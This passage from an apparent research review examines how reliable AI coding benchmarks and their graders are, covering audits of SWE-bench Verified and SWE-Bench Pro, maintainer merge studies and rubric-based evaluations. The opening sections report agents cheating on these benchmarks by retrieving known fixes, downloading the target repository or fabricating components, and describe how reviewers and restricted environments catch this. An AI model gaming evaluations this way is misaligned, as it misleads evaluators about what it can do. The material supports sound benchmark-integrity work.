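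Later models cheated far more often on SWE-Bench Pro. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to review successful runs from Scale AI's records, counting a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. On 49 tasks that all the compared Anthropic models had passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. On 104 tasks that OpenAI's models had passed, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

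The rate fell in the next models, to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the tasks than Fable 5, which had passed 12 of those 13 with a violation. A model that stops taking shortcuts can therefore score lower without being less capable. Luo and colleagues caution that the runs did not all have the same network access or settings, so the differences may not come only from the models.

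Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder reports that rates in those evaluations ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and that AISI considers training methods an important influence on cheating. The sharp drop in cheating with the newest models on SWE-Bench Pro fits that view.

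How often a model cheats also depends on the task. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench but 0.7% of runs on HCAST, another set of tasks, possibly because agents could see how RE-Bench calculates their scores.

### How evaluators screen for cheating

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by restricting what the agent can reach. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is moving its coding evaluations fully offline. Epoch AI also blocks network access and removes any project history later than the original issue.

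SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets the agent contact only the service that runs its model. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites and 25 downloaded the project they were meant to repair. The team also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Several agents that could not download a software component fabricated one, and their work passed in their own workspace but failed in the fresh copy.

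In one of three repairs that Luo and colleagues studied, blocking the recorded shortcut left the protected information available by other means. They therefore checked each repaired task by replaying the old shortcut, running new agents and examining any passes.

The other approach is to review transcripts, the records of what each agent did. CAISI uses several AI reviewers, and people check the results. It gives the reviewers the intended solution, which makes unintended ones easier to recognise. CAISI also advises evaluators to state the rules clearly in the task and to score violations as failures.

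AI reviewers detect cheating more reliably on simple tasks. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found them highly effective in clear cases of cheating on short programming problems, where extra hidden tests added little. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, AI reviewers caught 86 to 89% of cheating on such problems but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. The reviewers sometimes accepted a plausible engineering reason for code that contradicted the task description. If a reviewer catches half of all cheating, raises no false alarms and flags 5% of passes, then about 10% of passes involved cheating.

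Restricting the environment cannot remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 without network access, but some of those passes could come from memory.

### What happens to a score when evaluators discount these passes

Scoring every violation as a failure is a simple rule, but it assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. If q is the original score, g is the share of passes that involved cheating and r is the share of those that the model would have earned anyway, the honest score is:

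    q × (1 − g × (1 − r))

An experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding agents, shows how much r matters. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest reasoning setting. An AI reviewer found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes. Cursor then blocked the project history and most internet access and reran the benchmark. The first and last scores below are Cursor's, and the other two follow from its figures.

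| Treatment of the flagged passes | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 87.1% |
| Count them as failures | 32% |
| Leave those attempts out | 71% |
| Rerun the benchmark with access blocked | 73.0% |

The rerun implies that r was about 74%, so the model could solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. The GitHub experiment by Dan and colleagues gives a similar figure, 68% (237 of 351). Both estimates are approximate, because results vary between runs and blocking the internet can also remove legitimate help such as documentation.

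Leaving out the flagged attempts happens to give nearly the same score as the rerun here, but it could give a score that is far too high if the agent cheated mainly on the hardest tasks.

When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours), but removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

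METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

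## What human re-annotation found and what it missed

The counts of broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro come largely from people who read each task and judged whether it was fair. Reviewers overlook flaws and disagree with one another, and they usually see tasks chosen because models failed them.

### The 2024 screening campaign

To build Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers who knew Python screen 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants. The developers did not have to be experts in the projects, but they had time to study the code.

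Three developers labelled each task separately. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A 0 or 1 meant a minor problem at most, while a 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. The developers also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other serious problem in a text box, which was the only place to mention tests that a wrong patch could pass.

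OpenAI counted only the most severe of the three labels, so a single developer could remove a task. This rule flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks for these or other problems. Since the two flags add up to 99.4% but only 68.3% of tasks were removed, at least 31% must have had both. About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of them became Verified.

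### Did the benchmark only become easier?

With the Agentless scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise could have come from easier tasks, because the developers expected 91% of the tasks in Verified to take less than an hour, compared with 77.8% of those in the original.

Verified's larger share of tasks under one hour can explain only a little of the rise. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, its success rate on the shorter ones would have been 16/0.778, or 20.6%. At that rate, it would score 0.91 × 20.6, or 18.7%, on Verified.

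The mix of tasks could also have changed within the under-an-hour group, so OpenAI compared success rates in four difficulty bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and longer. If the only change in Verified were a larger share of easy tasks, the rate within each band would have stayed the same, as it roughly did for SWE-bench Lite, the easier subset. On Verified, the average rate across several scaffolds instead rose within individual bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain the most tasks. OpenAI took this as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

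The check is good evidence, but the developers estimated these times assuming that each task was sound. A vague issue that takes skill to interpret could therefore fall in an easy band, and removing it would raise the success rate in that band too.

The scores also show that many of the removed tasks were possible. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks that were kept, and those made up 31.7% of the total, it must have solved about 8% of the removed ones to reach 16% overall. OpenAI described the filter as probably overzealous.

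### How far the annotators agreed

OpenAI released all the labels, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) used them to build a test for automatic reviewers. The paper kept only the tasks on which all annotators agreed, then removed apparent labelling errors by hand. This left 1,076 tasks for the question about descriptions and 833 for the question about tests, or 63% and 49% of the 1,699. Before the errors were removed, annotators must have fully agreed on at least those shares of the tasks.

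Most of that agreement was probably about sound tasks. According to OpenAI's percentages, all three developers cleared about 1,048 descriptions, so few of the 1,076 could have been unanimous flags. Unless the hand cleaning removed nearly 300 tasks, most of the descriptions flagged as underspecified were flagged by only one or two of the three developers. The same calculation gives a similar result for the tests.

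When only one annotator flags a task as flawed, that annotator may have caught a defect that others missed or may be too strict. When the two engineers in the Longtail-SWE study discussed their disagreements, they usually concluded that one of them had missed a real defect. But their tasks had unusually many defects, so a lone flag in a typical benchmark is more likely to be a false alarm than it was in that study.

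Language models reproduced the 2024 labels poorly. In experiments for *SWE-rebench V2*, a model caught between 10% and 40% of the descriptions that the developers had flagged, depending on which of three versions of the instructions it received. Its verdicts matched the developers' on 65% to 69% of tasks, barely better than the 62% it would have matched by never flagging anything. The model may have been a poor judge, or the severest-label rule may have produced flags that no consistent standard could reproduce.

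ExLabel, the automatic reviewer in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, learns from earlier labels and did better on the cases where people agreed. On average, it wrongly flagged 3.3% of the sound descriptions and 15.1% of the sound tests. Tests therefore seem harder to judge than descriptions, for both people and models.

Annotators in later campaigns answered similar questions but removed far fewer tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven languages other than Python, had two annotators review each other's work and settle on one label. It removed 34% of 2,456 tasks, leaving 1,632. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile apps, removed 24.8% of 541 tasks.

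Part of the difference comes from the rule for combining labels. If the three developers in 2024 had flagged tasks independently, each would have needed to flag only 32% for the group to remove 68%. That is close to the rate for Multi-SWE-bench. The developers' flags were surely somewhat correlated, so their individual rates were probably higher, but the 68.3% still overstates how many tasks a typical reviewer would reject.

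### How flawed tasks survived three reviews

In February 2026, OpenAI's second review of Verified found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks, or about 82. All of these tasks had passed the 2024 screening, so none of the three developers who reviewed each one had rated either problem above 1.

A rough model shows how a severe rule can still leave many flawed tasks in place. Suppose that half of the original tasks were flawed and that the developers made their mistakes independently. To remove 68.3% of all tasks and leave flaws in 16.4% of the rest (82 of 500), each developer would have to miss 47% of the flawed tasks and wrongly flag 19% of the sound ones. The campaign would then have discarded about 400 sound tasks. Other starting assumptions give different numbers, but the same rule can clearly discard many sound tasks while keeping flawed ones.

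Some flaws are hard to see by reading, because an annotator has to imagine a valid solution that differs from the gold patch and then work out whether the tests would reject it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) argues that human annotation cannot reliably catch the hidden assumptions and brittle grading in modern benchmarks. Attempts by capable models help, because each one is a real alternative solution. In 2024, the best agents solved only about 20% of SWE-bench, so reviewers had few good attempts to learn from.

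Human review is also expensive. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* estimates that it takes just over an hour and costs about $100 per task, or roughly $170,000 for a set the size of the 2024 one. Aggarwal and Hu's language-model judges reviewed both benchmarks for $94.

### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI used an automatic filter to decide which SWE-Bench Pro tasks people would review. The filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 (39%), which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

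In one review, AI agents with access to the repository investigated each task. They could run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. A researcher then read the summaries of several independent investigations and made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the description, tests and gold patch before looking at the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements.

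The agent-assisted review flagged 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI combined these results to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The two reviews' categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels.

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1%, or 30 tasks, in the agent-assisted review. Without those tasks, the totals are 180 for the engineers and 170 for the agent-assisted review, so most of the gap came from tests that let wrong solutions pass. The remaining totals could still be close by coincidence if the two reviews picked different tasks.

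OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks. This is weaker support for the filter than it seems, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that it had flagged. OpenAI could have included some unflagged tasks to measure how often the engineers would call an ordinary task broken. OpenAI also doesn't explain why 37 of the 286 tasks are missing from the engineers' total. The engineers rated severity too, so they may have considered some faults too mild to count.

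The other 445 tasks received no deeper review. If one in ten of them is broken, the share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark is 33% by the agent-assisted count and 40% by the engineers' count. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and called for experienced developers to write new ones specifically to test models.

Scale AI tried to avoid the large task losses of the 2024 campaign by having experts clarify underspecified issues instead of discarding them, as its *SWE-Bench Pro Public* explains. This keeps harder and messier work in the benchmark, but it also keeps any unstated requirements the experts overlook. A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described checking the whole benchmark and finding 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The commenter had reported this on the benchmark's repository and received no reply. SWE-Bench Pro V2 later repaired many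 faults of this kind.

### Datacurve's random sample

The company Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, two months before OpenAI did, and compared it with DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each. Ten model configurations attempted every task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark, and a language model judged whether each patch solved the problem.

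SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in this comparison, and the result depends on how accurate its judge was.

If the false-acceptance rate α is 8.5% and the false-rejection rate β is 24%, a perfect model should score 76% on SWE-Bench Pro. The best model scored 80.3%, which would imply a true success rate of 106%. That is impossible, so at least one of the rates must be wrong for that model.

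This could be because the 900 attempts share only 30 sets of tests, one per task, and a few bad sets could produce most of the errors. If seven of the 30 tasks had tests that rejected every correct patch, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks in the whole benchmark would be about 10% to 42%.

### Why auditing failures gives a one-sided answer

Datacurve drew its tasks at random, but many audits begin with tasks that models fail. Reviewing failures is an efficient way to find over-strict tests, which reject correct work. An auditor who reads only failures will rarely find weak tests, though, because those tests let incorrect work pass.

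Suppose that a model attempts 500 tasks and passes 400. Of the passes, 40 are wrong, and of the 100 failures, 50 are correct.

| What the auditor checks | Corrected number of successes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 80% |
| Failures only | 450 | 90% |
| Passes only | 360 | 72% |
| Both | 410 | 82% |

The original score is off by only two points. A perfectly accurate audit of the failures alone increases that error, and so does an audit of the passes alone.

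OpenAI's February 2026 audit of Verified reviewed only tasks that had given o3 trouble. o3 repeatedly passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests are unlikely to reject every valid solution. But those tests may still accept wrong solutions, and weak tests would raise scores most in this group.

The filter in the July audit also relied partly on records of failed attempts, which may be why low coverage appeared to be a minor problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post that audited 100 random tasks, ranks lenient tests among the most common flaws. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, invited users should be able to register without an email address. Both relevant tests supply one, so neither checks the new feature. The post's author thinks the original developers had edited these tests only to fit a changed function, which was enough for the benchmark's collection script to include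 them.

Yu and colleagues instead started with patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. On most of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks they sampled, their stronger tests rejected some of these patches, though some of the rejections may have been unfair. Neither starting point is enough to estimate the benchmark's overall error, which requires a random sample of both passes and failures, and reviewers who don't know which is which.

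### Reconciling the estimates of false rejection

Published estimates of how often the tests reject correct work range from under 4% to 35%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates count.

| Estimate | Benchmark | What the reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain (2025) | Verified | 40 tasks that five leading systems all failed | 14 invalid, or 5–10% of the benchmark after extrapolation |
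| OpenAI (February 2026) | Verified | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 flawed, or at least 16% of the benchmark |
| METR (2026) | Verified | Failed patches for 27 issues | Valid patches rejected on 1 issue (3.7%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu (2026) | Verified | All 500 tasks, with language models as judges | 23% of tasks flagged as over-strict |
| Datacurve (May 2026) | Pro | 900 attempts at 30 random tasks | 24% of correct patches rejected |
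| OpenAI (July 2026) | Pro | 286 flagged tasks | 23–25% of tasks broken, leaving out low-coverage tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu (2026) | Pro | All 731 public tasks, with language models as judges | 35% of tasks flagged as over-strict |

Brand and Denain's estimate, published on Epoch AI's website, looks incompatible with OpenAI's 16%. They took the five leading submissions of June 2025 and found 85 tasks that none had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 implied that 6% of the benchmark was invalid. Extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

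If 35% of a group equals 10% of the benchmark, the group contains about 143 tasks, close to the 138 that OpenAI audited. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the share of these difficult tasks that reviewers considered flawed, 35% or 59%.

Chance explains some of this. The 95% confidence interval for 14 of 40 runs from about 21% to 52%, which would put the upper estimate anywhere from 6% to 15% of the benchmark. A difference in standards is a less likely explanation, because Brand and Denain were deliberately strict. They counted a task as invalid when its issue mentioned negative hours and the tests also checked negative minutes, even though many engineers would consider that a fair inference. The number of reviewers probably matters more, because at least six engineers examined each of OpenAI's tasks, and people who review the same task often notice different defects. OpenAI's figure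 is the better estimate of how many tasks have a material flaw.

METR's result is harder to reconcile with a flaw rate of 16%. A model that scores 60% on Verified fails 40% of the tasks. If it fails every flawed task, those tasks make up 41% of its failures (16.4/40). If its code were actually correct on all of them, METR should have seen about 11 valid patches among 27 issues.

However, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses a stricter meaning of "valid". Under it, tests wrongly reject a patch only if a maintainer would have merged it. Maintainers also object to poor style, and they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes when they reviewed them again without knowing who wrote them. They accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. At that rate, they would accept about four to six of 11 functionally correct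 patches.

One is still fewer than the four expected, but the sample is small, and a result of one or none would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The flawed tasks also tend to be difficult, so many of the patches that failed unfair tests were probably wrong anyway. METR's figure therefore suggests that corrected tests would accept few additional mergeable patches from models of that period. It is weak evidence of how many tasks are flawed, and a stronger model that writes correct code for most of the flawed tasks would have more correct patches rejected by the same tests.

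### Publishing the audit with the score

Readers could resolve many of these disagreements if auditors published their verdict on each task. OpenAI did so in 2024, so later researchers could measure how much the annotators agreed. It did not publish these verdicts for either of its 2026 audits.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for all published coding scores. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, how they checked for leaked solutions, and what remains uncertain. It would also list details, such as function names, that the tests require but the descriptions omit. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would also publish a score on that part.

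The second score could change how readers interpret a result. The best score on Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%. If that model failed all 82 flawed tasks, it solved 97% of the other 418. If it passed 31% of them, as leading systems do on the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, it solved 91% of the rest. Without the labels, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which figure is closer to the truth. Both figures would also be too high if some of the remaining 418 tasks have weak tests, so the cleaner part should exclude those tasks as well.

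Publishing a list of unstated requirements would give future models answers to learn. After its February audit, OpenAI recommended protecting benchmark data with passwords and marking it with canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers find the data and remove it from training sets. The same precautions could protect a task-by-task audit, though they depend on developers' cooperation.

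Ganhotra wants the rule to apply to companies' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on the Expert-SWE benchmark, compared with 68.5% for the previous model. It did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. Anthropic and Cursor have also published scores on internal coding benchmarks. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot check them for bad tests, so a description of the company's own audit may be the only evidence that the grading works.

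## Reviewers, rubrics and validation agents as graders

People can also grade an agent's patches directly. A reviewer can accept a valid solution that the original developer never thought of, and can notice a fault that no test covers. But reviewing is slow, and reviewers care about qualities that tests don't measure. In its March 2026 maintainer study, already mentioned for its check on false rejections, METR mainly examined how many patches the maintainers would merge out of those that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

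### What maintainers made of passing patches

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the tests.

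The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as the code stood before each fix. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and METR did not tell them where it came from. The 68% acceptance rate for human fixes comes from 47 original patches that METR mixed in with the AI ones. The maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls.

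METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate a patch-writer can expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Across the five models, the test score was on average 34.9 percentage points above the acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards.

| | Share of all tasks | Share of passing patches |
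|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 39% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 33% | 58% |

By this calculation, about 42% of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment. METR describes the share as roughly half.

METR calculated its margins of error as if the 68% were exact, although it comes from only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 53% to 81%, so the share of unmergeable patches would be anywhere from a quarter to a half. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these are part of their projects' history. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

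### Why they requested changes

For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, which included bad style and ignoring the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, so taste does not fully explain why maintainers reject patches that pass the tests.

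The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

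The maintainers had no access to tests or automatic style checks, because these would not run on the old versions of the projects, so they judged whether a patch worked mostly by reading it. An experienced maintainer can often spot a bug this way, but a failing test is stronger evidence of one. METR made the reviews more lenient in one respect by asking the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included tests, which a project might normally require.

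They also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. If a patch counts as a success when it is more than 80% of the way there, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points. So roughly a third of the gap came from patches that the maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready.

### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not state of the art at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn tasks alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study provides strong evidence that a gap exists but little evidence about whether it is growing.

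METR also converted both measures into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon but less confident in the exact values, because Verified's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths to estimate them well.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style and conventions. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, added that a twofold to tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months.

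The tasks were also fairly small. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025). That comparison used 18 issues from two large projects, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches, which all came from a single model. The 2026 study has better reviewers and more data, but it shows less about larger changes.

### Three meanings of a wrong patch

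Three studies have estimated that about 11%, 20% and 50% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests are wrong, but they define "wrong" differently.

| Study | A passing patch is wrong if | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | It behaves differently from the gold patch and a researcher is certain that the behaviour is wrong, or it fails the project's other tests | About 11% |
| SWE-ABS | It fails at least one of a set of stronger tests | About 20% |
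| METR | A maintainer would request changes, after allowing for rejected human patches | Roughly half |

A patch that crashes on ordinary input would probably be wrong by all three definitions. If a patch works but copies 50 lines of code that the project already has in a shared function, only a maintainer would object. If a patch's error message is sensible but worded differently from the gold patch's, an over-strict test could reject the patch even though a maintainer would accept it. The patches that fail the stronger tests are therefore not a subset of those that maintainers would refuse.

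Results also depend on how a study treats doubtful cases. PatchDiff counts them all as correct in its 11% figure, but a maintainer, who has to either accept a patch or request changes, would probably request changes in some of them.

The studies also used different agents, so the definitions can't explain all of the differences. The agents in PatchDiff were older than most of those in SWE-ABS, and METR's patches came from Epoch AI's runs, which tend to score lower than the developers' own runs. Isolating the effect of the definition would require applying all three definitions to the same patches.

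### Code that works and code that people would merge

Whether maintainers would merge a patch is a poor guide to some dangerous capabilities. A program that breaks into a computer or copies a model to another machine only has to work, and doesn't have to be maintainable or follow the conventions of the software it attacks. When measuring these capabilities, evaluators should count a patch as wrong only if it misbehaves, because a stricter standard could make a dangerous model look harmless.

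AI research is a harder case, because researchers keep using and changing the code. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement compares a model's help with that of a skilled research engineer, and an engineer is less helpful if nobody else can work with their code. But reviewers often send back engineers' first drafts too. If a researcher can fix a model's patch in five minutes, the model has done most of the work, even though METR's method would count the patch as rejected.

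A better measure for this threshold might be how much more human work the code needs before it is usable, measured in time. METR similarly suggests that future work compare how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished patch. Its maintainers already recorded how long they spent on each review and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves.

Correct behaviour matters even more in research than in ordinary programming, because a bug in an experiment can produce a plausible but false result. If a grader records only whether a patch is mergeable, such a bug can count the same as a badly named variable. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should record behavioural errors and style problems separately.

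Several newer evaluations are designed to assess more than hidden tests can. They differ in what the grader receives, who decides and how their developers check the results.

| Evaluation | What goes in | Who or what decides | How the makers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A patch and a rubric written by a project maintainer | Tests, scripts and language models | Attempts to cheat the rubric, alternative valid solutions and manual review |
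| Senior SWE-Bench | A patch and an expert's instructions for testing it | Tests, some written for that patch, and language models | Repeated runs on known good and empty solutions, with expert review |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Finished work on tasks from Epoch AI | People, using the standard for Epoch AI's employees | Practical use, as when Epoch AI partly automated a task |

### Rubrics written by maintainers

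Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the first version of FrontierCode in June 2026 with 150 tasks. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer also wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging a solution.

Some criteria use ordinary hidden tests, and others run the project's style checks or limit which files the agent may change. Another kind runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Where a valid solution might use different names from the hidden tests, another model adapts the tests or the code to fit each other. This should reduce false rejections, but if the model changes too much, it could also repair a real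 mistake.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which a solution must meet before anyone would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

In one task, the agent has to write a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. Some warnings are several lines long. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the standard error stream, where the function also writes. The program's output is identical to the approved solution's. But if somebody later changes where LOG_WARNING writes, only the first line of each warning will move. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero.

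A maintainer has good reason to refuse this patch, but a zero would be a misleading measure of whether the model can write a working program. Other criteria concern behaviour. FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, adds more checks for thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes it in similar code nearby. FrontierCode's score and its pass rate (the share of solutions that clear every blocker) both combine the two kinds of failure.

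According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the tasks in the new version have 43% more blockers. Extra blockers can catch more faults, but they can also reject more good work. If each blocker independently rejected 2% of good solutions, a task with seven blockers would reject 13% of them, and a task with ten would reject 18%.

To find such errors, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass the rubric with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution that differed from the reference. The author also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the rubric could tell them apart. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task. For 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged, partly because the reviews often found mistakes in unusual cases.

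Lu and colleagues report an improvement over older benchmarks but describe it inconsistently. In one place they report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another, 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Readers can't tell how many errors remain without the underlying rates. An 81% reduction would cut a 10% error rate to about 2%, but a 40% rate to about 8%.

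Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check the rubrics. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels an intermediate version "Not enough info". The label comes from a programme of benchmark reviews that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. Its leaderboard ranks coding models, including SWE-2, which is apparently its own. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, third among the eight models listed, but 23.9% on version 2.0, where it ranked sixth. That drop makes it less likely that Cognition designed the new version to favour its own model. But Cognition sells software engineering tools, so it still has a broader interest in a benchmark that makes software engineering look far from solved. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%.

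### Agents that write tests for each solution

The task descriptions in Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench are short and leave details such as function names open. A validation agent writes some of the tests after seeing the patch.

One task asks for a way to run several steps in Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. The original version recognises a multi-step task by a folder named "steps", but another developer could just as well have chosen "phases". An expert therefore writes general instructions, such as to check that the steps run in order and that Harbor combines their results correctly. The validation agent reads the patch to find which name it uses, then writes tests that run the new feature.

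A language model reviews the tests and can send them back for revision. The final tests run without a model, so a patch can't pass just by looking convincing. Tests written in advance still check that Harbor's existing single-step tasks work, because the names in those tasks are already fixed.

Snorkel AI allows the tests to check three kinds of requirement. The first is behaviour that the description requests. The second is established practice in the project that affects how the software works, such as using the existing login system. The third is general good practice with no sensible alternative. For example, a service that might return 20 million items should limit how many it sends at once, even if the description doesn't ask for a limit.

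The validation agent reads the patch before writing tests, so its tests could share the patch's mistakes. For example, if a patch combines results incorrectly, the agent might take that as the intended behaviour. The reviewing model can throw out a trial when the agent seems to be helping the solution pass. Snorkel AI also runs the process repeatedly on the reference solution, which should always pass, and on an empty one, which should always fail. A grader is more likely to go wrong on an unusual but valid design, or on a patch with one subtle bug, than on these easy cases. Snorkel AI also tests several reference solutions, which gives some protection against wrongly rejecting valid designs.

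Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, said the team had assumed a strong agent could write the tests from a single prompt, but that the agents made many different mistakes. The team had to add more expert guidance and the revision stage.

To check for impossible tasks, Snorkel AI also gave agents more detailed descriptions. The agents then solved all but about five of the 100 tasks, which suggests that few of the tasks are impossible. But the extra detail may also have steered agents towards designs that the graders assess correctly, so the graders may still reject correct solutions when agents get the normal descriptions.

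The benchmark reports two scores, which makes it more useful for assessing capability. A basic solve passes all the tests. A "tasteful" solve must also, according to language-model judges, avoid excess code, follow the project's practices and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists both rates, including those below.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of basic solves that are tasteful |
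|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1% | 6.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 2.1% | 22% |

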